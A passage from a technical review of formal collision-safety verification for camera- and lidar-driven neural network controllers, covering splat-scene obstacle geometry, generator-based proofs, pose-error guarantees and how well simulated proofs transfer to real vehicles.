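Hong, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *PolyMerge*, treat each blob as a solid ellipsoid that extends one standard deviation from its centre. In symbols, a point *p* is inside the obstacle if

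(*p* − *c*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*p* − *c*) ≤ 1

where *c* is the centre and *Σ* is now the blob's 3 × 3 covariance matrix. This is a fairly generous definition of free space. At the surface of the ellipsoid, the blob still has 61 percent of the opacity it has at its centre, so the camera sees some matter where the obstacle map has none. Overlapping neighbours fill part of that margin. One could also extend the ellipsoids to three standard deviations, where only 1 percent of the opacity remains, without changing the rest of the method.

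PolyMerge then encloses the ellipsoids in polytopes, which are convex polyhedra:

1. Divide space into small cubes and mark every cube that touches an ellipsoid.
2. Group neighbouring marked cubes, choose groups that together include all of them, and form the convex hull of each group. The selection tries to keep the amount of free space inside the hulls small.
3. Merge the two groups whose joint hull would enclose the least free space, and repeat until few enough polytopes remain.

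Hong and colleagues prove that the polytopes contain every ellipsoid however far the merging goes, because each step still covers every point that earlier steps covered. A collision check needs this property to be sound. The method they compared against, which extracts a surface mesh from the blobs and breaks it into convex parts, left some occupied space uncovered.

On nine test scenes with 1.06 to 1.61 million ellipsoids each, PolyMerge produced between 454 and 3,296 polytopes and made the files roughly 10 to 60 times smaller. Using fewer polytopes blocks more free space. In a test flight, a small Crazyflie drone flew through a hoop when 150 polytopes described the obstacles. With 10, a hull covered the hoop's opening and the drone had to fly around it.

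CamVerif's collision test could use these polytopes with little change, because its swept volumes are also convex polyhedra. Separate obstacle geometry also makes it easier to account for the vehicle's size. Hong and colleagues enlarge every obstacle by the drone's radius. This doesn't change the camera images, which are rendered from the original blobs, whereas thickening the trees in a triangle scene would change them.

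For the real flights, however, Hong and colleagues weakened the guarantee by deleting every marked cube that touched fewer than 30 ellipsoids. They did this to remove "floaters", stray ellipsoids in empty air that often appear in splat scenes and would block the drone's way. The same filter could also remove a thin wire represented by only a few ellipsoids. A collision proof would have to justify each deletion or keep the floaters as obstacles.

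The Crazyflie also relied on a motion-capture system for its position instead of steering by camera. Its safety filter, a program that changes a command as little as possible to keep the drone clear of the obstacles, used the polytopes. Other researchers have built such filters directly on the blobs. Tscholl, Nakka and Gunter (2025), in *Perception-Integrated Safety Critical Control via Analytic Collision Cone Barrier Functions*, compute for each blob the directions of flight that lead to a collision, so that the robot can react before it gets close. *CollisionSplatting* (2026) uses a probabilistic distance with an adjustable degree of caution. In *Conflict-Aware Active Perception and Control in 3D Gaussian Splatting Fields* (2026), filters of this kind kept 98 to 100 percent of simulated runs safe. All of these methods need obstacle geometry, and none proves anything about a network that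 turns images into commands.

### Has anyone closed the loop?

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a collision proof for an image-based network in a splat scene. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues describe their pipeline as "open loop", meaning that the camera's range of positions is an input and the network's outputs do not move the camera. They leave closed-loop systems and visual controllers to future work.

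Geng and colleagues verify a full control loop, but with a learned image generator instead of a splat scene. NVIDIA's *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* describes software that converts recorded drives into splat scenes, in which a simulated car's decisions determine what its cameras see next. This allows realistic testing of a controller, but not a proof that it avoids collisions.

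The tools needed for a proof exist. A verifier could bound the images from a region with AbstractSplat, find the possible commands with alpha-beta-CROWN, move the region and test the swept volume against PolyMerge's polytopes. CamVerif's flight past the pine trees took nine regions, so at 125 seconds per image, rendering would take only about 19 minutes. This estimate assumes that the looser bounds would rule out as many commands as interval images did. If they ruled out fewer, the search would have to follow more branches and dismiss more spurious collisions.

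Spurious collisions would be harder to rule out than in a triangle scene, because CamVerif's last resort is to divide a layer of undecided positions into exact invariant regions, which is not practical with splats. A verifier could still split the layer further, or confirm a collision by simulating a flight that ends in it. But if the layer led to an apparent collision that no simulated flight reproduced, the verifier might never produce a result. The method would be sound for the splat scene but, unlike CamVerif, probably not complete.

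## Verification without a full 3D scene

The methods described so far compute images from a model of everything the camera might see. Someone has to build that model, and the results cover only the objects and lighting it includes. Several research groups instead link the camera's position to its image using a floor plan, the dimensions of one runway or road sign, a few flat pictures, or a neural network trained to generate the camera's images. A proof then covers only the images that the chosen source can produce.

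### Lidar on a floor plan

The robot in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* moves on a flat map whose obstacles are polygons. Its lidar sends out beams in all directions, and each beam measures the distance to the nearest obstacle. The robot never turns, so each beam always points the same way.

A short formula for each beam replaces the renderer. Suppose a wall runs along the line *x* = 10, and a robot at *x* = 4 sends out a beam at 60 degrees to the shortest path to the wall. The beam travels (10 − 4)/cos 60° = 12 metres. For a robot at any *x* sending a beam at the same angle, the reading is 20 − 2*x*, so it falls by two centimetres for every centimetre the robot moves towards the wall. This formula is affine, meaning that it is a constant plus multiples of the coordinates. It holds as long as the beam hits this wall.

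The verifier divides the map into regions within which each lidar beam always hits the same obstacle edge. It draws lines from every obstacle corner, backwards along each beam direction, until they meet an obstacle. These lines and the obstacles' edges form the region boundaries. For a map with 8 corners and a lidar with 8 beams, the verifier found 111 regions in 0.02 seconds. With 12 corners and 298 beams, about as many as a real lidar has, it found 142,487 regions in 87 seconds.

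Lidar regions end only where a beam passes a corner, while a camera's invariant regions end wherever a vertex moves to a different pixel. Because readings vary within a lidar region, the verifier analyses the network by treating each ReLU neuron as a switch that is on when its input is positive. With all the switches fixed, the network is affine, like the lidar readings, and a solver can check whether any position in the region produces that setting. If none does, the solver returns a small group of conflicting conditions, which usually rules out many other settings.

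The neurons in a 32-neuron network have 4.3 billion possible on/off combinations, but only 11 could occur in the region that Sun, Khedr and Shoukry tested. Finding them took 2.8 seconds. With 702 neurons in one layer, it took almost two and a half hours. Adding layers increases the time even more, and a network with only 62 neurons in three layers took three and a half hours. The drone's network in AirVerif has five layers, one of which has 200 neurons, so this method could not have handled it.

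The verifier then draws an arrow from one region to another if the robot can get from the first to the second in one cycle. It marks every region that touches an obstacle as unsafe, then keeps marking regions that have an arrow to an unsafe one until there are no more to mark. A robot that starts in any remaining region never collides, however long it drives. This analysis is broader than AirVerif's because it finds safe starting positions all over the map instead of checking one given cube.

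It also takes far more computation. The largest map has about 20 billion ordered pairs of regions, so the verifier first tests groups of regions, formed using only a few of the beams. The experiments report times for the separate stages but no complete set of safe positions for any map. The definition of safety is also weaker because it checks only the robot's position at each time step, so a robot that passes through a thin wall between two steps counts as safe. AirVerif's swept volumes would detect that collision.

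### A runway written as a network

A runway seen from the air is simple enough to describe with formulas. In NNLander-VeriF, Santa Cruz and Shoukry reduce it to its two long edges, which are 3,000 metres long and 40 metres apart. The camera image is 16 by 16 pixels, and each pixel is 1 if a runway edge crosses it and 0 otherwise. A ReLU network computes these pixels from the aircraft's state, and its weights come from the geometry, not from training. Connecting this network to the controller gives a single network that turns the aircraft's state into a command, and ordinary network verifiers can analyse it.

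Perspective projection divides by depth, but a ReLU network can only compute piecewise linear functions. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore move the division out of the network. Instead of using the aircraft's position and pitch, they describe its state by where the two ends of a runway edge appear on the canvas, (*ζ*₁, *ζ*₂) and (*ζ*₃, *ζ*₄), and add a fifth number, *ζ*₅ = *ζ*₁*ζ*₄ − *ζ*₂*ζ*₃.

The network then checks whether the runway edge crosses any of a pixel's four sides. Two line segments cross if the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other. For a pixel side from A to B, this requires four numbers, one for each end of the two segments, and the sign of each number shows on which side that end lies. The number for A, for example, is

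(*ζ*₃ − *ζ*₁)·*A*ᵧ + (*ζ*₂ − *ζ*₄)·*A*ₓ + *ζ*₅

A's coordinates are fixed, so the formula contains no products of unknowns, which is why the fifth number was added. The network compares the signs of *a* and *b* by computing |*a* + *b*| − |*a*| − |*b*|, which is 0 when the signs match and negative when they differ. Each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). This takes 68 neurons per pixel for each runway edge, or 17,408 for the whole image. At the drone camera's resolution, it would take 163,268.

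For the proof, Santa Cruz and Shoukry divide the range of canvas coordinates into 4,096 cubes and build a graph of which cube can lead to which. They run the network only at the centre of each cube and allow the command elsewhere in the cube to differ by up to *μ*. They then increase *μ* for as long as the graph remains safe, up to 1.1 radians per second. The network verifier only has to confirm that the command in each cube stays within that distance of the command at the centre, which is easier than calculating how much it varies.

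The method is sound but not complete, because the allowance can add arrows that no real flight follows. Each cube took 76 seconds on average, so all 4,096 would take about 86 hours. The published times cover the first 500 cubes and 100 random ones. The check covered only 20 steps ahead, or 50 metres of flight at 0.1 seconds per step and 25 metres per second.

The images contain only the two runway edges, so the proof does not cover an approach over roads, hangars or snow. Santa Cruz and Shoukry also list the lack of image noise as a limitation.

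### Proving where the camera is

Two papers from 2026 extend this idea to flat objects of any shape and to cameras that move and turn freely. They prove how accurately a program can work out the camera's pose (its position and three angles) from an image of the object. Neither proves that a vehicle avoids collisions, but a pose guarantee could be half of such a proof, because it is a perception contract derived from geometry instead of collected data. If the guarantee limits position error to 40 centimetres, for example, an engineer can verify the controller for errors up to that size without using any images.

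*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) builds a geometric generative model, a network with fixed weights that draws a road sign or a set of runway markings from any pose. The model represents the object as a set of convex polygons and sets a pixel to 1 if it lies on the same side of all the edges of at least one polygon. For the runway markings, which have 19 polygons, the largest layer has 47 million nodes at 640 by 480 pixels. This layer is needed only before deployment, to train and test a much smaller network that estimates the pose from an image.

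The test covers a grid of poses, 1.58 million for the sign, with steps of 50 millimetres and 5 degrees. To extend the result to the poses in between, Santa Cruz and colleagues prove the limit

error ≤ (*δ* + *η*)(*L*₁*L*₂ + 1) + *ε*

where *ε* is the largest error on the grid and *η* is the grid step. *L*₁ limits how fast the image changes as the camera moves, and *L*₂ how fast the estimate changes with the image. Two poses that produce the same image can be at most *δ* apart. For the sign, *ε* is 375.4 millimetres, *L*₂ is 0.1651, *L*₁ is 1 and *δ* is 0, so the limit is 375.4 + 50 · 1.1651, or about 434 millimetres.

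The proof has a gap, however, because no finite *L*₁ exists for black-and-white images. An arbitrarily small movement can flip a pixel from 0 to 1. The value *δ* = 0 is also only an estimate, because poses between the grid points can produce the same image even though no two poses on the grid did. A sound version could instead bound the number of pixels that can flip within one grid step. For each object, all 500,000 sampled errors were within the calculated bounds, which is good evidence but does not close the gap.

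Even if the error limits are correct, the 2.03-metre limit for the runway markings is too loose to be useful. The markings are a small model that the camera views from 1.2 to 4 metres away, and a program that ignored the image and always guessed the middle of the allowed region would never be wrong by more than 1.64 metres. The median error is much smaller, at 128 millimetres. Standard geometric methods had a median error of about 4 millimetres on the sign, but they sometimes got its orientation wrong by more than 60 degrees or gave no usable answer.

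Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, avoid the trained network altogether and calculate a set of poses that must contain the true one:

1. Before deployment, divide all the possible poses into boxes. For each box, compute every pixel that the object could cover from some pose in the box.
2. When an image arrives, discard the boxes that cannot explain its white pixels.
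3. In each remaining box, find where the object's corners can lie in the image, and cut off the poses that would put them elsewhere.

The third step works because the first step records how each corner's position in the image depends on the pose, so a limit on that position also limits the pose.

In 100 simulated images of a runway number during a landing, the calculated set always contained the true pose. On average, it covered 0.16 percent of the volume of all possible poses. Because a pose has six dimensions, a box of that volume could still span about a third of the range in each dimension. The set also contained the true pose for all 138 real images of a road sign, which came from an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness at each pixel. For these images, the set covered 1.2 percent of the volume after noise removal.

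The guarantee assumes that the object is clearly visible and that noise never erases pixels along its edges. Processing each image took two to three seconds, during which the aircraft in NNLander-VeriF would fly 50 to 70 metres. Ladner and colleagues expect a faster programming language and graphics processors to reduce this time.

### Moving each object separately

Some scenes consist of a few objects that move in known ways in front of a fixed camera. Estornell and colleagues treat an image of such a scene as a stack of cut-out pictures. Each object has a picture and a mask marking the pixels that belong to it. The state of the vehicle or machine determines how far to shift, turn or scale each cut-out.

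One of their examples is Acrobot, a swinging arm with two links. The first link turns about a fixed point by an angle *θ*₁. The second turns by *θ*₂, and the end of the first link carries it along, so its picture also shifts by (*r* cos *θ*₁, *r* sin *θ*₁), where *r* is the length of the first link in pixels. If *Y*₀ is the background, *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the moved pictures, and *α*₁ and *α*₂ are the moved masks, the complete image is

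*Y* = *Y*₀(1 − *α*₁)(1 − *α*₂) + *α*₁*Y*₁(1 − *α*₂) + *α*₂*Y*₂

The verifier bounds each cut-out separately and then bounds this formula. It bounds the cut-outs with DeepG, a tool that samples some of the possible movements, fits a lower and an upper line to each pixel's value, and then shifts the lines far enough to guarantee that the value stays between them for every possible movement.

Bounding each pixel's value with lines preserves the relationship between pixels, which an interval image loses. Suppose an arm's edge sweeps across two neighbouring pixels and both brighten from 0 to 1 as the angle changes. If *t* is the fraction of the turn completed and the lines bound each pixel to within 0.1 of *t*, the two pixels differ by at most 0.2. The verifier passes these lines through the controller to get limits on the command. From those limits and the range of states, it calculates a box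 containing every possible next state, then repeats the process from that box.

Estornell and colleagues tested this on a pendulum, a cart that balances a pole, and Acrobot. The controllers had six fully connected layers and took colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels, or 30,000 numbers, about four times as many as the drone's network took. At that size, calculating limits on the image took 4.3 seconds per step for the pendulum, 17.3 for the cart and 26.2 for Acrobot. The resulting boxes remained informative for several steps but grew looser over time, especially for the angle of Acrobot's second link. They also tended to be looser at 100 by 100 pixels than at smaller sizes. The larger images may be the cause, or the controllers may be, since each image size needed its own network and some networks may behave more erratically than others.

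The computed limit on where the system can go is sound as long as the stacked image matches the one the controller receives. The method suits machines filmed from the side by a fixed camera. A drone flying between trees is harder to verify because nearby branches shift against each other and come into view from behind the trunk, which a flat picture cannot reproduce. Estornell and colleagues also say that applying the results outside a simulator would require further guarantees.

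### Networks that draw the camera's images

A learned image generator is a neural network that takes the vehicle's state and a short list of random numbers, called a code, and returns an image. It does not need measurements of any object. The state determines what the image should show, such as a car five metres ahead, and the code determines everything else, such as the car's colour or the weather. The generator is usually trained alongside a second network, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones while the generator learns to produce images that the second network classifies as real.

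Engineers attach the controller to the generator to form a single network, and the images exist only inside it. This network takes the state and the code, typically a handful of numbers, and outputs a command. Engineers can therefore verify it with tools for controllers that receive positions directly, although it is much larger than the networks those tools normally handle.

Katz and colleagues (2022) divide all states into a grid of cells, calculate limits on the command for each cell, and mark every cell the vehicle might reach next. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2025) identifies two reasons why this method overestimates where the vehicle can go.

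One weakness is that bounding the command before combining it with the states loses the link between each command and the state that caused it. Suppose a car is at a position *x* between −1 and 1 metre from the centre line, and its controller always halves the error by moving it by −*x*/2. The car's next position is *x*/2, which is within half a metre of the line. But a verifier that uses only the range of possible moves, −0.5 to 0.5, must allow for a car at 1 moving out to 1.5. After two cycles its limit is 2.25 metres, although the car is within 0.25 metres of the line. The method of Estornell and colleagues has the same weakness, because it also bounds the command first.

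The other reason is that whenever the set of possible positions covers a small part of a grid cell, the method counts the whole cell and starts the next cycle from all of it, so the extra positions accumulate over successive cycles.

Cai and colleagues address the first problem by adding the motion law to the network as another layer. The verifier calculates limits on the next state directly, which preserves the connection between state and command. In their taxiing example, where an aircraft steers along a runway, the motion law contains a tangent, which becomes infinite at 90 degrees. If the limits on the steering angle are loose enough to include 90 degrees, the limit on the next state becomes infinite too. For small ReLU networks, they therefore offer a second version, which calculates the network's possible outputs exactly and approximates the tangent with a straight line plus a margin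 for error.

Joining several copies of the generator, controller and motion law in a row reduces the grid problem. One large network then covers several cycles, and the verifier rounds up to whole cells only at the end of the row. In the paper's illustration, the old method marks nine cells after two cycles, while the two new versions mark four and three. Longer rows reduce the error further, but the network eventually becomes too large to verify.

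For taxiing, the old method's final set of reachable states was 175 percent larger than the new method's, so it could raise many more false alarms. The second test, an emergency braking system, used 24 times as many image values as the taxiing test. The new method could prove whole sets of states safe in this test, while the old method could not prove any state safe. Cai and colleagues describe their work as the first attempt to calculate the reachable states of a closed loop with convolutional and transformer layers.

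### Should the generator be random?

A generator's random code allows one proof to cover many conditions. If the training images include wet roads, low sun and cars of different colours, the generator can learn to draw them all, and the verifier can check every code in its range at once. The geometric methods above have nothing comparable. Their triangle scenes have fixed colours, so every change of light requires another scene and another proof.

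However, this coverage is hard to describe precisely because nobody assigns a meaning to the numbers in the code. An engineer can state that a proof holds for every code in the range, but not which depths of fog it includes. Conditions missing from the training images are probably missing from the proof too. The code also makes the limits looser, because Cai and colleagues let it take any value in every cycle. The verifier must therefore allow for bright sun in one image and heavy rain in the next, a tenth of a second later.

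In December 2025, Geng and colleagues removed the code from the generator. Their "deterministic world model" draws exactly one image for each state. It is trained to match both the pixels of the real image and the command that the controller gives for that image, so an error that changes the steering counts much more than a small error in the sky. This gives tighter limits but leaves out the variation in light and weather. In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues used a stochastic world model, in which one state can again produce different images.

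### What if the generator is wrong?

The main objection to all these generators is that the proof covers the images they produce, not the images the camera takes. If a generator never produces a pedestrian in dark clothes, a car that cannot detect such pedestrians could still be proved safe. Estornell and colleagues object that, because a learned model produces the images, the calculated set may not be a true over-approximation of what the real system can do.

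Cai and colleagues accept that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world. They argue that the generator still allows analysis beyond simulation and testing, and that nobody knows how to describe all the images possible in the real world. They also consider geometric camera models, such as AirVerif's, unsuitable for complex scenes. CamVerif's results on scenes with tens of thousands of edges have weakened this objection, but the argument for using a generator still holds. A triangle scene is also only a model of the world, but its errors are easier to find because an engineer can measure whether a wall is in the right place, whereas a generator's errors can appear at any state and in any part of the image.

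Geng and colleagues use conformal prediction to put a statistical limit on the mismatch. The method turns a set of observed errors into a limit on the next one. Suppose engineers choose 99 random starting states, run both the real system and the generator's version from each, and record the largest distance between the two trajectories. They sort the 99 distances and take the 95th smallest. If a new starting state is drawn the same way, its distance will be no greater than this with at least 95 percent probability. The verifier then enlarges its calculated set by that distance. If the enlarged set still misses every obstacle, the real system will avoid a collision from that starting state with at least 95 percent probability.

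The calculation needs no assumption about how or why the generator errs, but its result is weaker than the proofs in the rest of this field. It applies to a random start rather than every start, so a small group of starting states could always lead to a crash. It also requires future conditions to resemble those of the 99 runs, so a limit from summer runs does not apply in winter.

### The approaches compared

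A triangle scene is the better choice for a warehouse whose owner can measure every shelf, because it gives a guarantee for every start and the owner can check its assumptions with a tape measure. On a public road, no one can model every object and the light keeps changing, so a generator may be the only practical option, although its guarantee is weaker. Pose estimation is useful where a standard object, such as a runway marking, is always in view. The table lists all the approaches, including those from earlier sections. "Sound" means sound with respect to the model in the second column.

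| Approach | Model of the scene | Camera motion | Kind of guarantee | Largest case shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirVerif | Triangles | Position only | No collision, sound and complete | 636 edges for a whole starting cube |
| CamVerif | Triangles | Position only | No collision, sound and complete | 95,850 edges |
| AbstractSplat | Gaussian splats | Position and angles | Sound limits on images, no closed loop | 878,217 blobs |
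| Sun, Khedr and Shoukry | Floor plan, with lidar | Position only | No collision at any time step, sound | 142,487 regions, for the map alone |
| Santa Cruz and Shoukry | Two runway edges | Position and pitch | Avoids an unsafe state for 20 steps, sound | 16 × 16 pixels |
| Santa Cruz and colleagues | One flat object | Position and angles | Limit on pose error, with a gap in the proof | 19 polygons, 640 × 480 pixels |
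| Ladner and colleagues | One flat object | Position and angles | Set that contains the true pose, sound | 138 real images, 640 × 480 pixels |
| Estornell and colleagues | Stack of flat pictures | None, objects move | Sound limits on future states | 100 × 100 colour pixels |
| Cai and colleagues | Learned generator with random code | Whatever the state describes | Sound limits on future states | Emergency braking with a transformer |
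| Geng and colleagues | Learned generator without code | Whatever the state describes | Sound for the generator, statistical for the real system | Cart and pole, 8 percent undecided |

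## What a proof of safety covers on a real vehicle

A "safe" verdict applies only to one network with fixed weights, one way of rendering images, one 3D scene, one motion law and one set of starting positions. Retraining the network, changing the camera or moving a tree creates a new scene safety problem, which the old verdict does not cover. An "unsafe" verdict has the same limits, so a collision in the model is a good reason to test the real vehicle in that situation but does not prove that the vehicle would crash.

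### One new box beside the road

Suppose CamVerif has proved a road scene safe, and the network's only possible command from the starting cube is "straight". A tree stands 0.87 metres ahead and half a metre to the left, so the drone passes it. Someone then leaves a red box on the verge, ten metres ahead and three metres to the side, where no flight in the proof comes near it.

The box is 30 centimetres wide and high, so it covers about six pixels of the drone's image and can change 18 of the network's 7,203 inputs. If those changes switch the network's output from "straight" to "left", a drone that flies one metre per cycle hits the tree.

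The new scene may still be safe, and the verifier may be able to prove it without starting again. For each region in the old search tree, it would be enough to check that the box does not touch the swept volumes and that every command the new interval image allows is already in the tree. Only the first check is needed for regions from which the box is out of view, and for all of OSM London1, where the tree already contains all three commands in every region. This shortcut follows from the soundness proof, but the published algorithm does not include it.

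### Size, motion and moving obstacles

Habeeb and colleagues say that replacing the point-sized vehicle with a solid body would be easy, and they are probably right, though they have not done it. The verifier can attach the shape of the body to every point of the swept volume and test the larger solid for collisions. For a drone 40 centimetres wide, a swept volume one centimetre wide becomes 41 centimetres wide. The images still depend only on the camera's position, so the rest of the search stays the same. But the existing "safe" verdicts are for a point, so some might change for a solid body.

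Controllers are harder to verify when the camera turns, and Habeeb and colleagues have only sketched a way to include turning. Santa Cruz and Shoukry's runway model includes pitch. AbstractSplat computes bounds for turning cameras, but those bounds have not yet been used in closed-loop verification.

Habeeb and colleagues propose handling more realistic motion by over-approximating the positions after each cycle, but they have not tested this either. If gusts of wind can push the drone up to two centimetres either way in each cycle, for example, a region one centimetre wide could grow to 49 centimetres after 12 cycles. A wider region produces more varied images, so the network bounds rule out fewer commands. The real controller may steer against the wind, but the verifier can account for this only if it splits the region finely enough to separate the different commands. Inertia also complicates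 the proof, because two drones at the same position can record the same image and receive the same command but still end up in different places if their speeds differ.

Neither AirVerif nor CamVerif handles moving obstacles. An obstacle that moves on a fixed schedule, such as a conveyor, seems manageable. Each region in the search tree belongs to a particular cycle, so the verifier could use the scene as it will be at that moment and allow for the obstacle's movement in the collision test. Pedestrians are harder because their movements aren't known in advance. Someone who walks at one metre per second could be anywhere within ten metres after ten seconds. A verifier that treated all of that space as occupied could rarely prove anything useful, so a proof would need some assumption about how pedestrians behave.

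### Noise, light and errors in the scene

Interval images could include sensor noise with little extra programming. If noise can change a colour value by up to three, the verifier widens every range by three in both directions, so a value that was certainly 100 would range from 97 to 103. However, all 7,203 inputs would then vary, including those that previously had a single value, which makes the network harder to analyse. Noise also makes the images within an invariant region differ, so running the network once per region would no longer be enough.

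Mitra and colleagues describe a method that starts with a model of perfect perception and adds a model of disturbances, such as blur, learned from real data. Researchers have applied it to a simulated car on a hill and a small racing car. The safety guarantee depends on how accurately the learned model represents the real disturbances.

A uniform change in brightness could also widen the ranges, but shadows move with the sun and change shape. Perception contracts have produced more results on lighting than triangle scenes have. In a study of automated landing that Mitra and colleagues survey, researchers began with a wide range of lighting conditions and sun angles. They fitted a limit on the vision system's error to data from those conditions. If they could not prove the landing safe with that limit, they removed some conditions and tried again. They identified conditions in which landing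 was safe, assuming the error limit also holds for images outside the data.

Errors in the scene model affect both the collision test and the images. If objects may stand up to five centimetres from their recorded positions, the verifier can thicken every obstacle by five centimetres for the collision test. In the images, shifting a triangle has the same effect as shifting the camera the opposite way. CamVerif first draws each triangle separately, so it could account for these shifts by computing each triangle's ranges for a camera region enlarged by five centimetres on every side. The ranges would cover every combination of shifts, but they would be much looser because a one-centimetre region would become 11 centimetres wide. These margins do not account for objects missing from the model.

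Habeeb and colleagues suggest reconstructing real test tracks as triangle scenes and verifying vehicles in them. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, had already modelled part of a Californian test track in detail, though for simulation. They drove around the site to collect hundreds of gigabytes of lidar, camera and location data, then turned the data into a triangle mesh covered with tens of thousands of photographs. CamVerif could not use those photographs directly, because its triangles have colours only at their corners.

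### Do results from simulation hold on a track?

Habeeb and colleagues cite a study by Fremont and colleagues as evidence that simulated results transfer well to reality. That study ran one scenario 23 times on a track. Of the runs that the simulation had predicted would be unsafe, 62.5 percent were unsafe, and of those it had predicted would be safe, 93.3 percent were.

Researchers tested how a 2018 Lincoln MKZ turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian dummy crossed the road, paused and walked on. The car ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving program that detected obstacles by lidar, not by camera. The researchers counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the dummy. They simulated 1,294 variations, of which about 2 percent were unsafe, and chose seven to run on a test track: two unsafe (F), three marginally safe (M) and two clearly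 safe (S).

| Test case | Smallest distance in simulation | Smallest distances on the track | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06 to 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 1.58 to 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20 to 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40 to 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94 to 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79 to 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36 to 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

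The simulation was useful for choosing tests. Both cases it marked as unsafe led to unsafe runs on the track, including one collision. But the sample is too small for reliable percentages. Even if the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be about 24 to 91 percent for the first figure and 68 to almost 100 percent for the second.

The study also tested individual runs rather than verified regions. A proof about a region rules out collisions in the model from untested starting points in that region. It does not cover differences between the model and the car, which these results measure.

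A proof could apply to the real car if those differences had a known limit. If the real car always stays within half a metre of the modelled one, it is enough to prove that the modelled car stays more than half a metre from every obstacle. Fremont and colleagues measured the largest deviation between real and simulated trajectories in four track runs, using a metric that counts a one-metre shift or a one-second delay as 1. The average deviations were between 5 and 11. A five-metre margin would be impossible on the track's streets, which are about six metres wide. The researchers concluded that their simulation was not accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car.

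Some of the variation came from the software. In five simulations of the same test case, the trajectories differed by 1.1 to 3.7 on average, although the simulator itself was deterministic. AirVerif and CamVerif assume that the same image always leads to the same movement, which was apparently not true of this car.

### Measuring how well a model fits

Safety in a model and the model's fit to reality are separate questions, and Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, give each its own number. Their guarantee has the form "with confidence 1 − *γ*, the vehicle is safe with probability at least 1 − *β* in the new environment". They obtain it in three steps:

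1. Divide the vehicle's possible states into small bins. In each bin, record how often the vision system's estimate is wrong by each amount, and turn these frequencies into confidence intervals.
2. Assume the worst frequencies within those intervals and compute the lowest probability that the vehicle reaches its goal safely. This is 1 − *β*.
3. Collect data in the new environment and calculate how likely it is that the true frequencies there lie within the old intervals. This is 1 − *γ*.

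Suppose the estimate is correct for 90 of 100 images in clear weather. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate is about 82 to 95 percent, and the proof allows for any rate in this range. If the estimate is correct for only 70 of 100 images in fog, the true rate in fog is very unlikely to be in that range. The safety figure still holds in clear weather, but there is no reason to rely on it in fog.

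In the first experiment, a simulated vehicle had to reach a point whose position it could only estimate. Confidence in the model was between 65 and 78 percent in four environments like the original one. In ten environments where the researchers had added a constant error to the estimates, confidence was zero, and the vehicle succeeded in only 2.5 to 50.5 percent of runs.

This separation looks perfect partly because Peper and colleagues left out environments with smaller errors, which they could not clearly classify as inside or outside the model. The smallest error in the results was 2.45 units, while the vehicle only had to come within 2 units of its goal. It would be more useful to know whether the method detects a slight change that makes the vehicle a little less safe.

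The confidence figures are also weaker than the theorem suggests. Peper and colleagues report the median over all bins, so the confidence may be lower in up to half of them. Even the lowest value would be too high for the model as a whole, because the model is valid only if the frequencies in every bin lie within their intervals at once.

The guaranteed chance of success can be much lower than the success rate in simulation. The proof guaranteed only a 58 percent chance of success in the original environment, although every simulated run there succeeded. In a separate comparison, halving the width of the bins raised the guaranteed chance from 3.6 to 99.98 percent. A low guarantee may therefore be due to a coarse model rather than a dangerous vehicle.

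In the second experiment, a car had to gather speed in a valley to climb a hill, and a network estimated its position from noisy images. From one starting state, the proof gave a 99.91 percent chance of reaching the top within 200 steps. But in that state the car was already on the slope at top speed, only about four steps from the top. Both experiments were simulations, and Peper and colleagues leave physical vehicles to future work.

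An engineer could run a similar check for CamVerif by photographing the real scene from measured positions and testing whether the network's command for each photograph is among those the verifier listed for that region. The photograph and the rendered image would not have to match pixel by pixel, because only the command affects the drone's path. If 300 photographs from randomly chosen positions produced no mismatch, the mismatch rate for such positions would be below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Over a flight with 12 images, the chance of a command the proof did not consider could still be as high as 12 percent.

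### The distance to a self-driving car

The drone's network has five layers and takes one 49-by-49-pixel image as input. Mitra and colleagues compare the basic control loop with lane-keeping assistants and adaptive cruise control, which also use networks to interpret camera images in cars on the road. But they write that modern networks can have billions of parameters, which rules out formal verification for most realistic ones.

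The input is at least as big an obstacle as the network. A car with eight cameras, each recording 1920 by 1080 pixels, would produce almost 50 million colour values at a time, about 6,900 times as many as the drone. Alpha-beta-CROWN's results on VGGNet-16 are a poor guide here, because a car's movement can change far more of the image than some of those tasks allowed.

Driving software can also be more complicated than a single network that picks one of three commands. Apollo, for example, detects objects, predicts their movements and then plans a path. A proof about its perception network alone would not cover errors in prediction or planning, which Fremont and colleagues identified as the likely causes of five of the six unsafe track runs. One of the five involved a wrong prediction. In the other four, the planner typically switched back and forth between yielding to the dummy and overtaking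 it. The sixth run was the collision, which likely happened because Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second.

Many systems also combine several images over time, whereas most of the methods that Mitra and colleagues survey assume that each image is processed separately. When a system combines images, an invariant region no longer determines a single command, and the verifier would also have to track the contents of the system's memory.

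Falsification is currently more practical than proof for driving systems whose networks have hundreds of millions of parameters. Mitra and colleagues report that it has found failures in simulated systems of this size.

### Could a proof help a vehicle gain approval?

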